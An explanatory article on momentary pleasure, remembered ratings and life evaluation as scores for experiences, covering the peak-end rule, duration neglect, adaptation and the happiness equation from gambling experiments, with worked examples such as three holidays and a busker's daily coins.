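# Momentary Pleasure, Remembered Pleasure and Life Evaluation as Targets for Optimization

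## What are the three ways to score how good an experience was?

Psychologists, economists and statistical offices have three main ways to score how good an experience was. They can ask a person how they feel at each moment during the experience, ask for one overall rating after it ends, or ask the person to judge their life as a whole and see whether the experience changed the answer. The three scores can rank the same experiences differently, and they differ most when stimulation keeps rising because the person keeps getting used to it. Anyone who chooses experiences for other people, such as a doctor planning a procedure or a company whose software picks the next video, has to use one of these scores or a mixture of them. Much of the technical vocabulary comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and his terms appear here alongside plainer ones.

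### Liking from moment to moment

*Momentary liking* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is at one instant, as the person reports it or an instrument records it at that instant. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls this "instant utility". Zero on the scale is neutral, with pleasant moments above it and unpleasant ones below.

Researchers have measured moment-to-moment feelings in several ways. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt throughout short film clips. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. In everyday life, people can wear beepers that prompt them during the day to record what they are feeling. Researchers can supplement these reports by measuring small changes in facial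 expression, although the different measures agree only imperfectly. Constant reporting might also change the experience. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which it had little or no effect on people's overall verdict afterwards, but the feeling itself may still have changed.

Plotted against time, the readings trace a curve. *Total felt pleasure*, Kahneman's "total utility", is the area between that curve and the zero line, with any stretch below zero counting as a subtraction. If L(t) is momentary liking at time t and the episode lasts until time T, then

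total felt pleasure = ∫₀ᵀ L(t) dt

With readings at regular intervals, this becomes an ordinary sum. Ten minutes at +3 come to 30, twenty minutes at +3 come to 60, and five minutes at −4 subtract 20. Every minute counts equally, and the order of the moments doesn't affect the total. Researchers calculate this total rather than asking people to report it, and they must assume that a point on the scale means the same in the second minute as in the twentieth and that +6 is worth twice +3. Kahneman and colleagues give axioms under which adding the readings is justified.

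### Ratings given afterwards

A *remembered rating* (Kahneman's "remembered utility") is a person's single overall judgement of an episode after it has ended. The film viewers reported how much pleasure or displeasure they had experienced overall. The colonoscopy patients rated the total amount of pain on a 10-point scale and also ranked the procedure among other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe.

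Although these questions ask for a total, the answers mostly follow the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and in the final moments, a finding known as the *peak-end rule*. The length of the episode has little independent effect on the answers, which is called *duration neglect*.

Many surveys of feeling fall between a live reading and a remembered rating. A typical question, according to the World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries, is whether a person experienced enjoyment, or worry, during a lot of the previous day. People answer this from memory, though the memory is only a day old. The OECD (2025), which publishes guidelines for national statistical offices, considers questions with a short recall period, such as 24 hours, the most accurate for feelings. In an OECD working paper, Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues recommend short diaries in which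 people reconstruct their day, because these limit recall errors without asking too much of respondents.

### Judging a whole life

A *life evaluation* is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The best-known measure is a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for the person answering, to 10, the best possible. The interviewer asks which step they feel they are on now. The Gallup World Poll has asked this question since 2005, in most years surveying more than 100,000 people in some 140 countries and territories, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. In a similar question, people rate how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, from "not at all" to "completely".

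The ladder question doesn't mention pleasure or happiness. The World Happiness Report prefers it for ranking countries partly because people's emotions on a given day depend heavily on that day's events, while life evaluations reflect their circumstances more broadly. This breadth makes the ladder awkward for scoring a single experience. Someone who answers 7 is rating their life, so the score for last night's dinner would have to be their answer afterwards minus the answer they would have given without it. For most dinners, that difference is probably too small to detect.

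### Bentham, Edgeworth and the two toasters

The idea of adding up pleasure is much older than the surveys. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham listed the circumstances that make a pleasure more or less valuable to the person who has it. The first two are intensity and duration, which correspond to the height and width of the curve. The next two, certainty and nearness in time, matter mainly to someone weighing a pleasure in advance. To judge an act, Bentham would add up the values of all the pleasures it produces for a person, subtract all the pains, and do the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake. He meant this as a standard to keep in view and did not expect anyone to go through it before every decision.

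Bentham had no instrument for measuring pleasure. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined one, a "psychophysical machine" that would continually record how much pleasure a person felt and trace it as a curve on a moving surface. The area between the curve and the zero line would then be the person's quantity of happiness, or total felt pleasure, between two points in time.

Economists gradually gave up on the project. Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments for abandoning it. The first is that feelings can't be observed or measured. The second is that they don't need to be, because rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose what they enjoy most, so their choices already contain all the information. "Utility" came to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which Kahneman calls "decision utility". The knobs and beepers address the first argument.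 Kahneman and colleagues answer the second with an invented patient who owns two toasters.

A patient with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters. The one on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock when he removes the toast, and he gasps and snatches back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not expect another and is indifferent between the two toasters. An economist who knew only his preferences would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him, although the left one hurts him every time he uses it.

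Amnesia is an extreme case, but people with ordinary memories also choose based on what they remember. In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) follow Kahneman in distinguishing another quantity, "predicted utility", which is how much a person expects to like something. Berridge and Aldridge think that when the person has tried the thing before, memory of those occasions is perhaps the main source of the expectation. A distorted memory can then lead to a mistaken forecast, and the forecast to a choice that the person does not enjoy.

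### Adaptation and escalation

How something feels also depends on what the person is used to. In an example from Kahneman and colleagues, someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, and after a while reports that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures now produce the same neutral feeling as before. The *reference level* is the level of stimulation a person is used to, against which they feel anything new. *Adaptation* is the movement of that level towards the stimulation they are currently getting.

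Pleasures can fade in a similar way. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes one proposed mechanism, the opponent-process theory of drug use. A drug sets off a pleasant process, which triggers an unpleasant one that pulls feeling back towards neutral. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer while the pleasant one stays the same, so the drug gives less pleasure and stopping it feels worse.

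One response to a fading pleasure is to raise the dose. In an *escalating schedule*, stimulation rises from one period to the next, as when someone adds a little more chilli to the curry each week. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reproduces the definition of tolerance from DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, as needing markedly more of a substance for the desired effect or getting markedly less effect from the same amount. Whether a rising dose adds pleasure or only delays its decline depends on how fast the reference level rises to match it.

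### Liking and wanting

A person who keeps raising the dose evidently wants more, but may not like it more. *Liking* is the pleasure taken in something, *wanting* is the motivation to seek it, and experiments have separated the two. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two brain regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal facial reactions of enjoyment, such as licking their lips. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

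There is evidence from people too. In a study that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a saline infusion or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge and Aldridge interpret the "pleasure electrodes" of the 1960s the same way. A patient known as B-19 stimulated his own brain voraciously and protested when the researchers took the button away, but in the published accounts he never exclaims that it felt good. This case is weaker evidence because the original report lists "feelings of pleasure" among the effects.

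How often wanting and liking separate outside such settings is debatable. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats wanting without liking as a departure from the norm that at least often involves artificial interference with the dopamine system, such as by addictive drugs. Even if that is right, a count of button presses is an unreliable measure of pleasure, because the count alone does not show whether the case is a normal one.

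### Proxies and gaming

Button presses are an example of a *proxy*, a measurable score that someone uses in place of the thing they want. Suppose a restaurant owner wants diners to enjoy their evening, and pays the waiters according to the average score on the comment cards. A waiter can raise the average by looking after people well, but he can also raise it by handing cards only to tables that are already laughing, which makes nobody's evening better. This is *gaming*, which means raising a proxy without raising the thing it stands for.

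An *optimizer* is anything that searches for ways to raise a score and keeps the ones that work. It may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and it need not intend to cheat. A manager who tried twenty ways of distributing the cards and kept the one with the best average could easily end up giving them to the cheerful tables without knowing why the method worked.

### Three holidays

The three scores can disagree, as in this invented example. A woman who places herself on step 6 of the ladder takes three holidays in different years and rates each day from −10 to +10. The first is ten equally pleasant days in a cottage by a lake. The second is a four-day music festival that gets better as it goes on. The third is a wet, footsore six-day walk with a brother, during which they make peace after years of not speaking. Each remembered rating in the table is the average of her ratings for the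 best day and the last day, following the peak-end rule.

| Holiday | Daily liking | Total felt pleasure | Remembered rating | Ladder step, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake cottage | +5 on each of ten days | 50 | 5 | 6, 6 |
| Festival | +4, +5, +9, +8 | 26 | 8.5 | 6, 6 |
| Walk with her brother | −1, 0, +1, +2, +3, +3 | 8 | 3 | 6, 7 |

The cottage wins on total felt pleasure, the festival on the remembered rating, and the walk on life evaluation.

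The totals also depend on the *scoring window*, the period a score covers. Kahneman and colleagues count a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it as a single outcome. In an Association for Psychological Science cover story on holidays, one research team suggests that people may travel partly because they know they will enjoy the anticipation and the memories for longer than the trip itself. If memories of the festival added one point to each of the next thirty days, and memories of the cottage added none, the festival's total would rise from 26 to 56, above the cottage's 50.

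The same cover story reports a study of students' spring-break trips in which remembered experience directly predicted the desire to go again. The researchers concluded that ratings made during a trip may be closer to the experience itself, while ratings made afterwards may better predict choice. If she is like those students, she will go back to the festival, even though she felt about half as much total pleasure during it as she did at the cottage.

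## How do people turn a stretch of feeling into one remembered rating?

The woman in the holiday example remembers the festival best because her remembered ratings follow the peak-end rule. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tested this rule in the early 1990s using film clips, medical procedures and very cold water. Later tests using sweets, meals, music and holidays have had mixed results.

### The formula and two episodes of pain

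Written as a formula, the rule is:

remembered rating = (peak + end) / 2

The *peak* is the reading furthest from neutral, and the *end* is the reading at or near the finish. A painful episode with a worst moment of 8 and a final moment of 4 scores 6, the average of the two, however long it lasts.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged someone else's discomfort from a list of ratings. The person had supposedly given these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, every five minutes during an experience such as exposure to a loud drill. Two of the lists were identical except that one had an extra rating at the end.

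| Readings | Length | Total (readings × 5 minutes) | Plain average | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 minutes | 75 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 20 minutes | 95 | 4.75 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The longer episode contains all the pain of the shorter one plus five more minutes of pain, yet people judged it much less unpleasant. This violates *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make the episode worse. Across all the lists, peak and end together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in people's judgements. The episode's length accounted for only another 3 percent.

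The average of the readings also falls when the extra five minutes are added, from 5 to 4.75, so someone who averaged the readings would prefer the longer episode too. If the extra reading had been 6 instead of 4, the peak-end score would still have improved, from 8 to 7, but the average would have worsened, from 5 to 5.25. In general, extra pain at the end improves the peak-end score if it is milder than the previous ending. It improves the average only if it is milder than the average so far, and it never improves the total.

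In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2008) point out that memory played no part in the original demonstration of duration neglect, since participants had the numbers in front of them. They also report that graphs eliminate the neglect. A graph shows duration as width, which is hard to overlook. Some of the early neglect may therefore have come from how the experimenters presented the episodes, and better evidence has to come from people rating their own experiences.

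### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed plotless film clips to 32 students at Berkeley. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a long version and a short version made from roughly the first third of the long one. The pleasant clips averaged 37 seconds in the short version and 111 in the long one, and the unpleasant clips averaged 29 and 84. Every student saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one.

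The students used the sliding knob while each clip ran, then marked their overall rating on a 100-millimetre line. For each student, Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated how closely the overall ratings followed the peak and end of the knob ratings and the length of the clips. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| What the ratings were compared with | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
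|---|---|---|
| Peak and end combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Peak alone | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End alone | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Length of clip | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length of clip, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

(Kahneman's later summary gives the correlation for pleasant clips as 0.77.)

Length had some effect on the ratings of unpleasant clips, but apparently only because the clips felt worse as they went on. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed the long versions to 20 more people and asked how the clips had changed. For unpleasant clips, 72 percent of the answers were that the viewer's feelings had got worse, and 83 percent were that the content had stayed the same. Once the researchers took the worsening feelings into account, length explained almost nothing more.

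The researchers acknowledge a weakness in that last calculation. A longer clip gives a viewer more opportunities to reach a high peak, so holding the peak constant also removes part of the effect of length. They put more trust in the overall pattern of results. Making the unpleasant clips about three times as long raised the average displeasure rating only from 55 to 65 out of 100. A rating of 55 could not have tripled on a 100-point scale, but it could have risen well above 65. The students had also noticed the difference in length, estimating on average that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

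Viewers reported less overall pleasure from the longer versions of two of the pleasant clips, even though those versions gave them more seconds of pleasure. Waves breaking on a beach scored 51 in the short version and 45 in the long one, although the average knob reading stayed above neutral until the end. A film of a puppy playing with a flower fell from 34 to 30. Only 16 students saw each version, so either difference could be due to chance, but both are in the direction that averaging would produce.

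In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips for a videotape that other people would supposedly watch. Half knew about the ranking beforehand, and the others learned of it only after seeing every clip. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew beforehand and 0.12 among those who had to rely on memory. Length seems to matter even less once the impatience of sitting through a long clip has worn off.

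### Colonoscopies

The Toronto colonoscopy patients, who rated their discomfort every minute, had procedures lasting between 4 and 69 minutes. The average of each patient's worst and final readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the patient's later rating of total pain, while the length of the procedure had a correlation of 0.03. Patients who had long procedures reported hardly any more total pain, on average, than those who had short ones. The patients rated their total pain both immediately and a month later, and the worst and final readings predicted both ratings.

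The result also holds when patients give no ratings during the procedure. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues describe 53 such patients. An observer in the room estimated their discomfort every minute, and the peak and end of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own ratings afterwards.

The doctors who performed the examinations neglected duration as well. Their answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the examination had lasted (a correlation of 0.05).

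These correlations don't prove that a gentle ending causes a less unpleasant memory, because a procedure that ends painfully may also have been difficult in other ways. Redelmeier and Kahneman therefore ran a randomized trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute added mild discomfort, but for many patients it was less painful than the moments before it. The researchers did not tell the patients about the change. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it as less unpleasant overall, a highly statistically significant difference. The researchers hoped that a less unpleasant memory would make patients more willing to return for another colonoscopy.

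### Cold water and loud noise

In the cold-water experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 male students chose which of two painful trials to repeat. In the short trial, each man held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the men did the short trial first.

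The men showed their discomfort by turning a dial that ran from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.7 points during the extra half-minute, which was still unpleasant.

The experimenter told the men that they would have a third trial and could choose which of the earlier two to repeat. Of the 32 men, 22 (69 percent) chose the long one, even though the short one would have meant less pain. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people made the same choice, bringing the total to 46 of 69, or two thirds.

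Men who had felt the water getting warmer were also more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who reported little or no improvement. The peak-end rule predicts this kind of difference, because for those 11 men the two trials had about the same peak and end.

Most of the men also misremembered the trials. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. They were mostly right about which trial had lasted longer, but they gave this little weight. After comparing the two durations, one man muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues consider the choice a mistake, since they doubt that anyone would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds to keep his hand in slowly warming water.

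Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with unpleasant sounds. People heard ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and also the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. When they had to choose which to hear again, they tended to choose the longer noise. This preference persisted with practice, over a series of ten choices, five of which were between a longer sound and a shorter one.

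### A representative moment

Kahneman and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that people look back on an episode by constructing a *representative moment*, a kind of collage of a few striking instants, and report how they feel about that rather than adding up the whole episode. Fredrickson and Kahneman illustrate the idea with the novelist Milan Kundera's line that "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". The peak and the end of the episode usually contribute most to the representative moment.

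The cold-water readings show how an extra half-minute of pain can make the representative moment less unpleasant, even though it adds to the total pain. For the 21 men who felt the water getting warmer, discomfort averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If 8.5 was close to the worst they felt, the short trial has a representative moment of about 8.5, because its peak and end are about the same. The long trial has the same peak but ends at 4.4, so its representative moment is the average of the two, about 6.5.

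People leave an episode's length out of their remembered rating even when they know how long it lasted, unless something draws their attention to it. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who saw descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side almost always chose the one with less pain. Most people who judged such episodes one at a time followed the peak-end rule. The men in the cold-water experiment compared two memories that they disliked to different degrees, and apparently never considered whether one trial contained all of the other.

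This way of remembering may have been good enough for survival. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which rats' fear after repeated electric shocks depended on the strength of the shocks but not their duration. An animal deciding whether to return to a place needs to know how bad things can get there more than it needs an accurate total of its past suffering.

The same habit can make people remember an experience as good when it was bad overall. For example, an hour of pleasure at +8 followed by ten hours of mild misery at −2 totals 8 − 20 = −12, but its peak-end score is (8 − 2) / 2 = +3. Kahneman and colleagues speculate that duration neglect plays a part in the attitudes of addicts who don't regret their addiction.

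### How well the rule predicts

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from research on the peak-end rule. Peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at 0.581 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and the correlation held under most of the conditions examined. Duration had essentially no effect. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), used 85 studies of peaks and 95 studies of endings and found a correlation of 0.57.

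A correlation of 0.58 is large for psychology, but it means that peak and end account for only about a third of the variation in ratings (0.581² ≈ 0.34). When people judged lists of numbers, peak and end accounted for 94 percent of the variation. Real experiences contain far more than a list does, and people use rating scales in different ways.

Alaybek and colleagues also found that the peak-end score predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the amount of variation, but only about as well as the average of all the moments. Similarly, Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated the average feeling during each film clip, found that it added no new information, and kept peak and end as the simpler measure.

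The two scores perform so similarly partly because they usually agree. If one holiday has a better best day and a better last day than another, its average is likely to be higher too. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, show that someone who compares experiences by the peak-end rule can still prefer the ones that are better on average.

For example, the plain averages for the three holidays are 6.5 for the festival, 5 for the cottage and 1.3 for the walk, the same order as their remembered ratings.

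The woman's preference for the festival therefore isn't evidence that she relies on peaks and endings. To find out, one would need to change the festival so that the scores move in different directions. Adding a fifth day at +7, for instance, would raise the total from 26 to 33 and the average from 6.5 to 6.6, but lower the peak-end score from 8.5 to 8. Many experiments on the rule lack such a comparison. The four quieter seconds in the noise experiment, for example, lowered the average loudness as well as the final loudness, so people who averaged everything they heard could also have preferred the longer sound.

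Duration neglect is better supported than the special importance of peaks and endings, because it doesn't depend on which kind of average people use. Even a plain average of every moment doesn't take into account how long the experience lasted.

### Whether endings carry extra weight

In a paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis conclude that a moment doesn't gain extra influence over the overall rating merely by coming last. They reproduced results that look like an end effect, but their further evidence suggested that other processes caused them.

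An ending can look influential because the worst moment happened to come near it. The founding experiments contain some support for this explanation. In the unpleasant film clips, feelings tended to get worse until the clip stopped, so peak and end were nearly the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.91. When Fredrickson and Kahneman held the peak constant, the end had almost no remaining relationship with the ratings of these clips (0.04), though it still had a modest one for the pleasant clips (0.25).

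An ending may also matter because of what it means to the person. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the conversations would end that day, and others expected to continue another time. Among those who thought they were ending, feelings during the last session closely matched their judgment of the whole relationship. Among those who expected to continue, the two did not correspond, even though the last session was just as fresh in their minds. A review, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000), calls the evidence for the peak-end rule robust but qualified and recommends more attention to the personal meaning of particular moments.

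The timing of the question may also matter. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, compared good beginnings with good endings and concluded that people's preferences depend on when they are asked. Kahneman and colleagues had already suspected that the opening moments dominate some memories, and had mentioned cases in which only the end counts, such as when hours of pleasant hope end in disappointment.

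The dispute doesn't change the result of the colonoscopy trial, since patients did give better ratings after the extra minute, whatever the reason. It matters more to someone who can rearrange an experience without adding anything. Suppose a physiotherapist has three knee exercises with pain ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and can do them in any order. If endings carry extra weight, she should finish with the mildest, which gives a peak-end score of 5, compared with 8 if she finishes with the most painful. If her patients remember a plain average, every order scores 5, and she can choose whichever is best for the knee.

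### Sweets, meals and music

In the film, cold-water, sound and colonoscopy studies, people sat or lay still through experiences that lasted from a few seconds to about an hour. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may be specific to short, passive episodes that contain either pleasure or displeasure but not both. Apart from the pleasant film clips, their evidence came from discomfort and pain.

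Do, Rupert and Wolford extended the rule to presents in 2008. They gave students DVDs from a list the students had chosen themselves. Students who received a great DVD followed by an average one were less satisfied than those who received only a great one. Children out trick-or-treating were likewise less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with just the chocolate bar. This result would be strange if it held generally, because the less happy children had more sweets.

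Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat this result with many more people. They calculated that the original DVD experiment had only about a 53 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the sweets experiment about 30 percent. Their own three experiments included 988 people aged 2 to 97. Each person received a more desirable gift, a less desirable one, or both in either order, and then rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale of smiling faces.

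| Gift | Sweets, 560 people of all ages | Sweets, 203 students | Toys, 118 children aged 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better gift alone | 5.72 | 6.02 | 6.04 |
| Worse gift alone | 4.53 | 5.08 | 3.70 |
| Better, then worse | 5.76 | 5.90 | 5.50 |
| Worse, then better | 5.59 | 5.68 | 5.46 |

(The table leaves out 107 younger children in the toy experiment, who liked both toys about equally.)

Averaging the better and worse gifts doesn't fit the scores for sweets well. It predicts that people who received the better sweet first would score about 5.1 in the first experiment and 5.6 in the second, but they scored 5.76 and 5.90, close to the scores for the better sweet alone. Adding fits no better, because two sweets didn't please people more than one. The toy results are closer to the original finding, but the drop from 6.04 to 5.50 was small enough to be chance. Scores dropped by a similar amount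 when the better toy came last, where the peak-end rule predicts no drop. Across all three experiments, Mah and Bernstein found the data nearly eight times as likely if there was no peak-end effect as if there was one, under their standard assumptions about its size.

These experiments also have limits. People rated the sweets and toys as soon as they received them, before eating or playing with them, so they were judging the receipt of a gift and had little to remember. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people can judge something so brief and simple accurately without a shortcut. They also suggest that the original finding may have arisen because the chocolate bar raised the children's expectations, or the level they were used to, so that the bubblegum felt like a disappointment.

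The results for longer pleasures are mixed. According to Mah and Bernstein, researchers have found the peak-end rule in people's memories of pieces of music, pleasant study sessions and favourable assessments from classmates. But Rode, Rozin and Durlach found little or no sign of it in judgements of enjoyable meals. An indifferent side dish after an excellent steak, for example, may not spoil the memory of the dinner. This may be because people can judge a meal dish by dish, while music is continuous, as the pain of the cold water was. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by presenting the same pleasure both continuously and in separate parts.

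### Days and holidays

Kemp, Burt and Furneaux found little or no peak-end effect in memories of holidays, according to Mah and Bernstein. The remembered ratings in the holiday example are therefore less certain than the formula makes them look. A holiday lasts for days, and people talk about it, look at photographs of it and decide which parts make a good story.

The formula can also be ambiguous for long experiences. The cold water was unpleasant throughout, so its peak was its worst moment, but most days contain both pleasant and unpleasant moments. Suppose a tourist enjoys a boat trip at +6, loses his passport at −6 and ends the day with supper at +2. The formula gives the day +4 if the boat trip is the peak and −2 if the lost passport is. It doesn't specify which to use when they are equally intense, and a small change in either rating could switch the day's score from one to the other.

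Talya Miron-Shatz studied days of this mixed kind in *Evaluating multiepisode events* (2009). People's ratings of a day were related to its lowest point, but not to its highest point or its end. The lost passport would then affect the rating more than the boat trip, and the supper would do little to raise it.

A much larger dataset gives the rule more support. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed four studies in which 1,889 participants repeatedly reported their feelings in everyday life, producing 131,575 readings in total. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced people's later judgements of how they had felt over the whole period. But the influence depended on whether the question asked for a general verdict or something more specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as a single moment,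 a day or a week.

Peaks and endings can influence memories of everyday life, but the size of the effect depends on researchers' choices, such as what counts as the end. A colonoscopy has a clear end, but the end of a month might be its last hour or its last week. A researcher who tries several definitions has several chances of finding an effect.

Because the wording of the question matters, a better question might recover some of what memory leaves out. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers gives an estimate of total felt pleasure or pain. Someone who remembers 20 minutes at an average discomfort of 4 would score 80, and someone who remembers 10 minutes at 6 would score 60, although the shorter episode felt worse on average. Peaks and endings may still bias people's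 averages. But the men in the cold-water experiment mostly knew which trial had lasted longer, and this method would at least use that knowledge.

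## How does rising stimulation feel, and how is it remembered?

An experience that keeps getting better ends near its best moment, so the peak-end rule predicts that people will rate it highly in memory. How it feels along the way depends on what the person has come to expect. Most of the evidence on how it feels comes from gambling games, in which researchers can set every outcome and repeatedly ask players how happy they are. The evidence on memory and choice comes from experiments in which researchers present meals, pain, exercise or coins in rising or falling order.

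### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose 150 times between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The players started with £20 and could win up to £3 at a time. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. The players finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier. Their average happiness had gone from 60 to 54, a difference small enough to be chance.

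The researchers explained the ups and downs with this equation for happiness after trial t:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the trials so far, from j = 1 to t. The terms are:

- w₀ is the player's baseline happiness.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, if the player took the safe option on trial j.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, if the player took that instead. It is the average of the two possible outcomes.
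- RPEⱼ is the *reward prediction error*, the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value. A gamble between £0 and £2 has an expected value of £1, so winning gives an error of +£1 and losing gives −£1.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the effect of older trials.

The other three w's are weights, which the researchers estimated separately for each player. The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of £1 just won (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). On average, the equation accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a player's happiness.

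All three weights were positive, and surprises had more weight than expectations. Because the surprise is the outcome minus the expected value, the two gamble terms can be rearranged:

w₂ EV + w₃ (outcome − EV) = w₃ outcome − (w₃ − w₂) EV

A high expectation is pleasant while it lasts, but it reduces happiness more when the outcome arrives. A prize of £0 made players happier if the alternative was losing £2 and less happy if it was winning £2. Rutledge and colleagues apply the same equation to a late flight. If passengers first hear that there is a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, and then that the delay will be one hour, the equation predicts that the bad news will leave the average passenger happier overall, though they add that the airline might regret mentioning the longer delay.

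The pattern held when the screen always showed the players' earnings, which suggests they weren't simply reporting how much they had won. In another version, the researchers hid the results of half the gambles, and a promising gamble still made players happier. A phone game with 18,420 unpaid players gave similar weights. A preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the original results.

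### Why a steady reward wears off

In these games the screen showed both possible outcomes, so players knew what to expect. In everyday life people learn what to expect from what they have been getting. The result is adaptation, which *The pursuit of happiness* calls the hedonic treadmill.

Suppose a busker who usually earns nothing before nine starts getting £2 from the same commuter every morning. He expects nothing on the first morning, £1 on the second and £2 from then on. Each pound of surprise adds 4 points to his happiness, each pound he expects adds 1, and half of the previous day's effect carries over. These weights are invented but follow the pattern in the data.

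| Morning | Expected | Received | Surprise | Added today | Carried over | Happiness above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £2 | +£2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | +£1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | £2 | £2 | £0 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | £2 | £2 | £0 | 2 | 3.25 | 5.25 |

If the coins keep coming, his happiness settles at 4 points above baseline, half the first morning's rise. He still gets some happiness from looking forward to the £2, but the money no longer surprises him. To surprise him by £2 on the third morning, the commuter would have had to give him £4. If she walks past without giving him anything on the fifth morning, he drops to about 3.4 points below baseline, although he has lost nothing he had two weeks earlier.

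Theories of mood disagree about how much of the benefit remains. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, explain that mood in such models comes to follow the rate at which rewards change. In an earlier model by some of them, mood instead follows the average level of reward, minus the effort of getting it. Under the first kind of model, the busker's mood returns to neutral once the £2 is routine, whereas under the second he stays happier for as long as the commuter keeps paying.

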